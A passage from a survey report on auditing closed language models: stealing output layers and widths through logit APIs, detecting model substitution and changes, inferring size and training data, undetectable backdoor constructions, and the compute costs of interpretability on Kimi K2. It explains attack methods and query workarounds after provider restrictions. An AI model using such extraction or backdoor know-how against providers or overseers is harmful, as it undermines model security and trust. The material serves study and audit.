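OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the team not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in use. For ada and babbage, the team recovered the whole output layer for under $20 in total. After the best possible change of coordinates, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. By comparison, random weights had an error of about 0.02 in the team's tests on open-weight models. The team did not extract the output layers of the other three models, to protect OpenAI's weights, and it deleted the data it had collected.

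Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists of log-probabilities from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and because faulty data can only make the width look larger. About 500 corrupted lists would account for the difference. Most known models with that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they suggested a similar number of active parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the confirmed widths, since it depends on guesses about the data and about how OpenAI designs its models.

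Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in holding companies to account. Two models are very unlikely to have the same subspace by chance, so a model's subspace works as its signature. In one test, they took an output from a version of a small Pythia model saved partway through training. The output fitted the subspace of that version but not of any other they tried, including the ones saved just before and after.

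A customer could use the signature to monitor a hosted model. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the company may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace also changes, the company has probably retrained the last layer. This would help researchers replicating a study check whether they are still testing the same model. The signature could also expose a company selling access to someone else's open-weight model under its own name, although the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

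### How providers changed their APIs

Members of Carlini's team had the basic idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. According to their blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic's API had no logit bias, so its models were never vulnerable.

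Both companies restricted the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. OpenAI's customers had to work out the details themselves on the company's developer forum. In a thread titled *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities the API returned. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. Customers could no longer look up the log-probability of a token outside the top 20.

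This made the attack require more queries but did not prevent it. Even without log-probabilities, researchers can raise the bias on a token until it becomes the model's first choice. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's logit. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the method that used both bias and log-probabilities.

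Finlayson and colleagues had argued against such restrictions. They thought that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor copy it, and that the restrictions would deprive customers of a way to check what they were paying for. Carlini and colleagues also thought that learning the output layer had no immediate practical consequences, but they worried that later attacks might recover more.

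Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial APIs have since removed logit bias and now give a log-probability only for the token the model produced. To estimate the width under these conditions, they use strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and different alphabets, which make the model spread its probability over many tokens. They sample each prompt up to a million times, keep the tokens that turned up for nearly all the prompts, and examine the resulting table much as Carlini's team did.

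On 32 open-weight models, the estimates were off by an average of 23%. Four were exactly right and twelve were within 10%. The method used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. The median was about 400 billion tokens per model. At one dollar per million tokens, a rough estimate of a single number would cost about $400,000.

An API can also leak information without revealing any probabilities. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) considered an API that lists the whole vocabulary from most to least likely. They treated each token's position in the ranking as a logit and applied the same decomposition to Pythia 70M, a very small open-weight model. This revealed the model's width and an approximation of its output layer.

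The result weakens one defence that Carlini's team had proposed, replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A customer could ask for the top token, ban it, and repeat until they had the full ranking. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues recommend that providers who publish rankings include only the top *d* tokens, which would preserve the signature but protect the weights.

Providers can also mislead outsiders about the width, so an auditor who suspects a company of deception cannot rely on measuring it. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding columns to *W* and feeding them random noise too weak to noticeably affect the model's predictions.

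### The ellipsoid

Outsiders can also use the effects of normalisation, which rescales every hidden state to about the same length, apart from learned adjustments that researchers can treat as part of *W*. The hidden states therefore lie on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the logits lie on its surface.

In the worked example, all three hidden states have length 5. The alternative *W* would require hidden states of (5, 0), (5, 5) and (7, 4), whose lengths are about 5, 7.1 and 8.1, so an outsider who knows that the lengths must be equal can reject it. The outsider cannot rule out a 90-degree rotation of every hidden state with a matching rotation of the rows of *W*, because this would leave both the lengths and the logits unchanged. The ellipsoid thus narrows the uncertainty from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one, which can only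 rotate or reflect. This reduces the number of unknown values from *d*² to about half of *d*².

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on a model with 14 million parameters. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) analyses the method in more detail using an artificial model with a width of 64, and recovers *W* up to a rotation with only rounding errors. Khilar also added noise to the logits, a defence that providers have considered. As the noise increased, the recovered weights became steadily less accurate, but the recovered width was correct at every level tested.

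For large models, fitting the ellipsoid is impractical. In *d* dimensions, it takes roughly *d*²/2 lists of logits, which is over 8 million for a width of 4,096. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the data would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. The paper's rough extrapolation puts the computing time for a typical model with 70 billion parameters at thousands of years.

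### One layer deeper

Once researchers know *W* up to a rotation, they also know the final hidden states up to the same rotation, and can use them to study the block that produced them. Khilar's paper examines the intrinsic dimension of these states, which is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the set. A circle lies in two-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a point on it can only move along the curve.

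Khilar built a model in which an MLP with 32 neurons processed inputs that varied in only eight dimensions. The hidden states had 64 entries but occupied just 40 dimensions, eight from the input and 32 from the neurons. Singular value decomposition therefore gave a width of 40 instead of 64, with no sign of the error. Khilar then analysed small neighbourhoods of points, where a curved surface is almost flat, and found an intrinsic dimension of 7 or 8. In a version without the MLP, singular value decomposition gave 64 and the local analysis gave 62. A large gap between the two results suggests that a nonlinear layer has mapped lower-dimensional inputs onto a curved surface that spans more dimensions.

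Detecting such a layer is much easier than recovering its weights. In Khilar's model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the first half of the MLP could change without affecting any output, because they acted only on directions in which the inputs never varied. Khilar could also add two neurons that cancelled each other out. No number of queries could distinguish these versions of the model. This is a stronger obstacle than the one Carlini's team described in 2024, where their linear algebra stops working at the first nonlinear step.

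Someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour can ignore weights that never affect its output, but these weights matter more for interpretability. It is unclear how far these results apply to real language models, whose inputs may vary in many more dimensions. Measuring intrinsic dimension requires many hidden states that are very close together, which an outsider who can only change a prompt one token at a time may struggle to produce.

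### What the output layer can tell an investigator

The output layer is a small part of a large model. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 and a width of 8,192, so its output layer contains about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. In a trillion-parameter model with the same vocabulary and width, the share would be about 0.1%, or 0.2% if the width were doubled. Recovering Llama 3 70B's output layer up to an invertible matrix would still leave 8,192², or about 67 million, numbers undetermined.

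The hidden states may be the more useful gain for safety research. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries, and an unknown change of coordinates only changes which weights it needs. An outsider with complete lists of logits could therefore train a linear probe on a closed model's final hidden states and, with enough data, do as well as someone inside the company using the same states. They could check, for instance, whether these states distinguish conservative from liberal users even when the model's answers look the same.

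Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much information reaches the logits. They showed three open-weight models pictures of coloured shapes and asked whether a particular object was present, then trained probes to identify other facts about the picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best hidden state identified the object's colour 85% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. A probe on a few dozen of the top logits did equally well. When the researchers hid all but the top 20 logits for each question, as some commercial APIs do, accuracy fell to at most 48%.

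Less of the information about the rest of the picture reached the logits. When estimating the number of background objects, the probe on the best hidden state was off by 0.6 on average and the one limited to 20 logits by about 1.55, not much better than the baseline of 2. A failed probe on the logits is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't encoded something. The model might also use the information later, because attention in each block draws on hidden states from earlier in the network, which the logits may not reflect.

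Recovering the output layer reveals very little about how a model reaches its answers, because that computation happens in the attention and MLP blocks, which remain hidden. *W* also would not reveal a backdoor trained into the earlier blocks. If the training left the last layer unchanged, the safe and compromised models would have the same output layer.

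## What else a closed model's outputs reveal

A closed model's outputs can reveal more than its width and output layer. Researchers have used text, token counts and response times to check whether a company has swapped its model, estimate the model's size and guess what its training data contained. They usually measure a method's reliability on open-weight models, so its accuracy on closed models is less certain.

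### Checking which model an API serves

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. To save money, a company might quantise a model (store its weights with fewer digits) or send some requests to a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a statistical test to detect such changes. An auditor collects one set of answers by running the published weights and another from the API, then tests whether both could come from the same probability distribution. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. In summer 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released.

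Such a difference does not prove that a company is cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that differences in serving software could produce false results, even with a reputable provider. The test also detected quantisation less than 20% of the time in the paper's experiments on a smaller model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that text alone can show that a service does not match its description, but not which component changed or whether the change was deliberate.

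*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate substitution from honest variation. The auditor uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how improbable each reply is. The provider's sampling settings shift all these scores together, so the method first corrects for them by fitting a single temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. It then counts the replies that are still far more improbable than expected, since these may come from another model.

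On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The team also simulated dishonest services in which a substitute model answered 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected it in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform.

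These tests need the claimed model's weights. For a closed model, an auditor can use answers from the developer's official API as the reference, but this can only check resellers, not the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 research papers that had used unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The team tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with LLMmap, a program that compares a service's answers to fixed questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two that were advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

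Zhang's team set up three honest endpoints and three with substitutes to measure the tests' error rates. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. For Gao's test, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. At LLMmap's rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches. But the three substitutes imitated patterns that the team had already detected, so other kinds of substitution might be harder to catch.

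A fingerprint match does not guarantee the same behaviour either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

### Detecting changes

To check only whether a model has changed, an auditor can compare an endpoint's current answers with its past ones. This doesn't require the weights, so it also works on closed models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests.

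The team tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. The test scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.915), compared with 50% for guessing. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. When the team asked companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details.

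*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text alone. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method uses prompts that leave two tokens almost tied for first place. At a temperature of zero, the software should always choose the top token, but small numerical variations make it alternate between the two. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

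This method achieved an AUC of 0.9 in similar experiments. Over 23 days, it detected lasting changes on eight of 53 commercial endpoints. One of these changes matched an announcement by the provider Together AI that it had replaced one Mistral model with another. The team chose mostly cheap endpoints, so the results are weak evidence of how often frontier models change. In a separate survey, the method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token.

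### What token counts show

APIs usually report the number of tokens in a prompt, because customers pay by the token. Suppose one service reports 12, 40 and 95 tokens for three texts, and another reports 19, 47 and 102 for the same texts. The constant difference of seven suggests that both use the same tokenizer, and that the second adds a fixed block of text, perhaps a hidden prompt, to every request.

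Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether token counts could reveal that two models belong to the same family. Chen sent 30 texts, including Chinese, computer code and emoji, to each pair of endpoints and scored the pair by the share of texts on which their token counts differed by the most common amount. On 12 pairs of known models, a threshold of 0.725 separated related from unrelated models perfectly. Chen then applied the same threshold to 12 new pairs, but rate limits, account restrictions and missing counts left only six that could be compared. The test classified both unrelated pairs correctly but recognised only two of the four related pairs.

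Matching counts are therefore good evidence that two services split and package text in the same way, but differing counts do not show that their models are unrelated. A dishonest service could also falsify the counts.

### Estimating a model's size

Analysts often estimate the size of a closed model from its price and speed. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more, because they depend on assumptions about hardware, quantisation and how many requests the company processes together.

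Li instead tests how many obscure facts a model knows. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store the answer in its weights, and larger models can store more such facts. Li asked 93 open-weight models up to 1,400 questions and predicted the size of each from the results of the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. For a closed model, the 90% prediction interval is about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of one trillion parameters has an interval of about 330 billion to 3 trillion. The estimate will be too low if the model refuses questions it could answer. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) similarly derives lower bounds on size from how well models continue well-known texts.

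Response times also give clues to a model's size, because a deeper or wider model takes longer to process a prompt before producing its first token. Ellis and colleagues combined their width estimates with measured delays to calculate depth and total size. For open-weight models with over 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 53%, provided the width estimate was accurate. These methods can distinguish a small model from a huge one, but they cannot reliably distinguish a model from a slightly larger successor.

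### Testing for training data

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data can try membership inference, which uses the model's responses to judge whether the data included a particular text. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on, but also to text that is simply predictable. The strongest tests therefore compare the model with many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it.

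Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used reference models to infer whether particular texts were in the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attacks worked, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Outsiders cannot afford to train many reference models at frontier scale, and an API may not return the probabilities the attacks need.

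The evidence about any single text also weakens as developers train larger models on more data and repeat each text fewer times. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift towards testing whole datasets, which combines weak signals from many texts. So an outsider might find evidence that a large collection of virology papers was in the training data, but probably could not tell whether one particular paper was.

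### Hidden prompts and filters

A customer's message may pass through other components before and after it reaches the language model. The company may add web search, filters that block some answers, or a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the customer does not see. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that outsiders cannot reliably separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

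If token counts are always too high by the same amount, a hidden prompt may be the cause, and a change detector may react when the company edits that prompt. But retraining or new hardware could also set off the detector. The signature that Finlayson's team found in the logits could help distinguish a new prompt from a retrained last layer, but collecting it requires more information than most APIs now provide.

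### Different computations with the same outputs

Even perfect knowledge of a model's outputs would not reveal how it computes them. Take two small networks that return the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*. Both use ReLU, a common function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

Network A: *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*)

Network B: (*x* + *y*)/2 + ½ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ½ReLU(*y* − *x*)

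Network A starts with the second number and adds the difference if the first is larger. Network B starts with the average and adds half the distance between the numbers. They agree for every possible *x* and *y*, but ablating their ReLU neurons exposes the difference:

| Input | Network A | Network B | A after ablation | B after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 | 5 |
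| (2, 5) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Someone who could only send inputs could never tell the networks apart. Their differences don't affect users unless someone alters the networks, but they matter to a researcher who wants to explain a behaviour or predict the effect of an edit.

In practice, outsiders do not learn a language model's complete input-output function either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

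### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier can exploit the inputs that nobody tests. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps the ability to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

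The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. If the input contains a valid signature, the altered classifier gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. To find an input that exposes the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes that a secure signature scheme exists. It holds even if the tester can query both the original and the altered classifier, but it does not cover a tester who can read the weights.

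Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box version for some simpler kinds of model, but not for transformers. One is a method called random Fourier features, which transforms the inputs with random numbers and trains a simple classifier on the result. The malicious trainer follows this procedure exactly but chooses numbers that only appear random. A tester with all the weights and training data still could not efficiently detect the backdoor, assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That assumption rests on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables (the sparse PCA problem).

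AI systems have recently found new weaknesses in cryptography, but the published results do not refute the signature or lattice assumptions. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The black-box proof needs only one secure signature scheme, and the flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which include one.

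Researchers have also scrutinized the lattice assumption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a quantum attack on two lattice-based standards, but that the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A panel of cryptographers found no new way for conventional computers to break widely used lattice schemes, and no improved quantum attack on less structured lattices.

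In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive a faster attack on related problems. The attack depends on a theorem from other preprints, and its running time would still grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. Goldwasser's team assumed only that no polynomial-time attack exists, so an attack like this could force a malicious trainer to use larger numbers but would not invalidate the proof.

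### How far training narrows the possibilities

These results show what is possible, but a defender of behavioural methods can reply that ordinary models are not built to deceive a tester. Developers use similar architectures, data and training methods, which make some internal computations much more likely than others. Li's size estimates give this reply some support. A developer could in theory add billions of useless weights without changing any answer, so no set of questions could reveal a model's size. Yet Li found that knowledge of obscure facts predicted size fairly well across models from 19 developers.

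Inferring a model's mechanism is harder than inferring its size. The small modular-addition network's answers would not have suggested that it used Fourier transforms. Researchers could now look for the same method in similar networks, but outsiders often don't know how similar a closed model's architecture and training are to those of the open models researchers have studied.

The reply also holds only if nobody has tampered with the model, and an auditor may be trying to find out whether anyone has. Companies cannot always rule out tampering by their own staff. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount that the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025, and that the company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents.

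## What it costs to analyse a trillion-parameter model from the inside

Researchers who download an open-weight model have access to its weights and activations, which a closed model's customers do not. Premise 3 of the observability argument is that these researchers also have the resources to use that access on models of the size that matters. In 2024, most interpretability researchers studied much weaker models than they could have downloaded. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that the engineering needed to run larger models was part of the reason.

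### Running Kimi K2 and saving its activations

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, it has a trillion parameters, 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The published weights use one byte each, so they take up about 1 terabyte (TB), compared with 2 TB at the more common two bytes per weight.

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that run large models, along with data about the text it is processing. The *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* from vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives a minimum of 16 Nvidia H800 GPUs for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Together, these GPUs have 1.28 TB of memory and would cost about $35,000 a month at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour.

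Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, lowers the hardware cost. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* reports that Kimi K2.6 takes up about 594 gigabytes at four bits per weight and runs on one machine with eight H200 GPUs. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists the same hardware as the minimum for Kimi K2 Thinking. However, the rounding can slightly alter the activations, which matters to a researcher who wants to study the original network.

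Activations take up far more space than text. Saving one hidden state per layer, at two bytes per number, requires

61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes per token

or about 0.87 megabytes (MB). A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the activations are roughly 200,000 times as large as the text that produced them. A billion tokens would fill 0.87 petabytes (PB), or 870 TB. At an assumed $20 per TB per month, storage would cost about $17,000 a month. Saving the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts as well would roughly triple that.

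Researchers can avoid most of this cost by storing only the text and rerunning the model when they need the activations. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight in use, and K2 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token. A billion tokens therefore take about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.02% of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

### How mixture-of-experts routing changes the costs

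K2 uses only 32 billion weights per token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In a dense model, each layer has one MLP, which processes every token. In 60 of K2's 61 layers, 384 smaller MLPs, called experts, replace it. A small router scores these experts for each token, sends the token's hidden state to the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. One additional expert processes every token.

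A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Adding experts also doesn't increase the size of the hidden states, which depends only on the width. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes dictionaries for a dense model with 27 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 5,120, and for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 2,048. Saving a hidden state from every layer therefore takes 3.3 times as much space for the dense model, although it has fewer parameters.

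Studying the experts themselves is harder. Each of K2's experts has 2,048 neurons, for a total of about 47 million, but only 1.1 million are active for a given token. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert processes one token in 48. A researcher who wants a million examples from one expert would then need to run about 48 million tokens through the model, and many more if the expert handles a rare subject.

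Researchers could also treat whole experts as the unit of study. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts are less likely than neurons in dense models to respond to several unrelated things, and identifies hundreds that specialise in particular tasks. K2 has 23,040 experts for its routers to choose from, so a list of what each expert does would be about 2,000 times shorter than a list of what each neuron does.

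### Probes, steering and ablation

The linear probe needs the fewest computing resources of the common tools. For K2, it has one weight for each of the 7,168 entries of a hidden state, plus a constant. Saving one hidden state for each of 10,000 labelled training statements takes 143 MB. A trained probe can also run alongside the model. On the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, discussed probes that add almost no delay.

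The labels may cost more than the computing. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares truth probes at a million labels. In dense Qwen3.5 models, the fitted error fell from 0.089 at 3 billion parameters to 0.028 at 34.7 billion, so larger models were easier to probe. A mixture-of-experts model from the same family, with about 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active, had an error of 0.044, like a dense model somewhat smaller than its total size. This is encouraging for work on K2, but the largest mixture-of-experts model in the comparison had only 48 billion parameters.

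Steering also takes little compute. Researchers often find a steering direction by running two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, averaging the hidden states for each set and subtracting one average from the other. Adding the result to a hidden state takes 7,168 additions, which is negligible compared with the 64 billion operations K2 performs per token. Most of the compute goes into repeating the experiment with different layers, strengths and prompts.

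The number of runs needed for ablation can grow very quickly. Removing each of K2's 23,040 experts in turn and testing the model on 100 prompts each time would take 2.3 million runs. Doing the same for every pair of experts would take 26.5 billion. Researchers therefore need some idea of which components matter before they start.

Large models are also harder to program for, because the software has to split the weights across several GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) builds steering and the logit lens into such software, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The logit lens multiplies a hidden state from partway through the network by the unembedding matrix, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. K2's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so each list of logits is 22 times as long as the hidden state. The software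 saves memory by collecting the hidden states during the run and converting them to logits afterwards.

Outsiders have already steered much larger models. On the same podcast, Goodfire changed internal features of a trillion-parameter model as it ran.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, which makes it useful for finding unexpected ones. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the calculation, which in slightly simpler notation is

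*f* = σ(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Here *x* is an activation from the language model and *f* is a much longer list of numbers, one per feature. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Each column of *D* is the direction that represents one feature, and *x̂* is the attempt to rebuild *x* from the active features. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *a*, *b* and the thresholds to minimise

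‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty, λ. Suppose the autoencoder could rebuild an activation with 10 features and a squared error of 1, or with 50 features and a squared error of 0.5. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 1.1 and 1.0, so training favours 50 features. If λ is 0.02, the totals are 1.2 and 1.5, so training favours 10. For most of the final dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues replaced this penalty with one that pushes the number of active features towards a chosen target.

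The compute and storage needed depend on the number of features, the number of layers and the amount of text. A dictionary of a million features for one layer of K2 would have 2 × 7,168 × 1 million, or about 14 billion, parameters. Google DeepMind trained each dictionary in its first large collection on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Saving the hidden states from one layer of K2 for that many tokens would take 57 to 229 TB.

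That collection, *Gemma Scope* (2024), covers every layer of two models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and some layers of one with 27 billion. It contains over 400 dictionaries with more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations and used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also estimated this as about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter model.

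Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. It reports storing about 110 PB of data and training over a trillion parameters for its analysis tools, more than 20 times as many parameters as the five models have combined.

Developers have published results from large dictionaries that each cover a single layer of a frontier model. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) lists one with 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and one with 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a later OpenAI dictionary of 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o. OpenAI trained it on the base model and applied it to versions with further training, so it did not have to train a new dictionary for each.

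Outsiders have worked at a similar scale. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 and called them the first for any model of that size. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026, described collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. Pour Demain's secure-enclave trial with GLM-5.1 is another example.

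Some of the training may be unnecessary. In one setting tested in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using 100 times as much data raised an automated interpretability score only from 0.659 to 0.683. But according to the paper, dictionaries that perform similarly need not contain the same features, so a dictionary trained on less data may not be a substitute for one trained on more.

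Outsiders may also lack suitable text for training dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues trained their base-model dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma's training data. Moonshot released K2's code and weights but not its training data, so an outsider would have to choose other text and might miss features that rarely appear in it. Michaelov and colleagues argue more generally that studying a model's mechanisms sometimes requires its training data or training code as well as its weights.

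### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at some point in the network but not how the model computed them. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features.

Researchers can then trace how one feature affects another. They run a prompt, replace the MLPs with transcoders, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is then its activation multiplied by its effect per unit. If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a later feature, it contributes 1.5. Repeating this for all the active features gives an attribution graph, which researchers prune to the features that matter most for the next token. Because attention is held fixed, the graph does not show why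 the model moved information from one token to another.

A single feature may be spread across several layers, which clutters the graph. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this problem by letting a feature read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. McDougall and colleagues found that they needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on a prediction. But each feature needs a separate set of weights for every layer it writes to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. For K2, with a million features per layer, the sizes would be:

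| Tool | Trained parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 7,169 |
| Sparse autoencoder or transcoder for one layer | 14 billion |
| Sparse autoencoders or transcoders for all 61 layers | 875 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 14 trillion |

The cross-layer transcoder would be 14 times as large as K2. Researchers could use fewer features. McDougall's team also wrote software that skips inactive features, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. Even so, Google released cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

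Researchers who want to know what a round of training changed can model the change alone, rather than the whole model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Its adapters learn the difference between the two models' MLPs. Attribution graphs traced the reasoning-trained model's expressions of hesitation to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features shortened the model's answers, often without reducing their accuracy.

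### Descriptions in plain language

Some researchers train natural-language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing interpretability results, includes examples from Anthropic.

Some tools use a language model to describe another model's hidden states in text. A person can read these descriptions immediately, but producing them requires training and running additional language models. At 100 tokens per hidden state, describing all of K2's layers for a million-token text would take 6.1 billion tokens. It is more practical to describe only a few hidden states, picked out by a method that needs less compute.

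### Long agent runs

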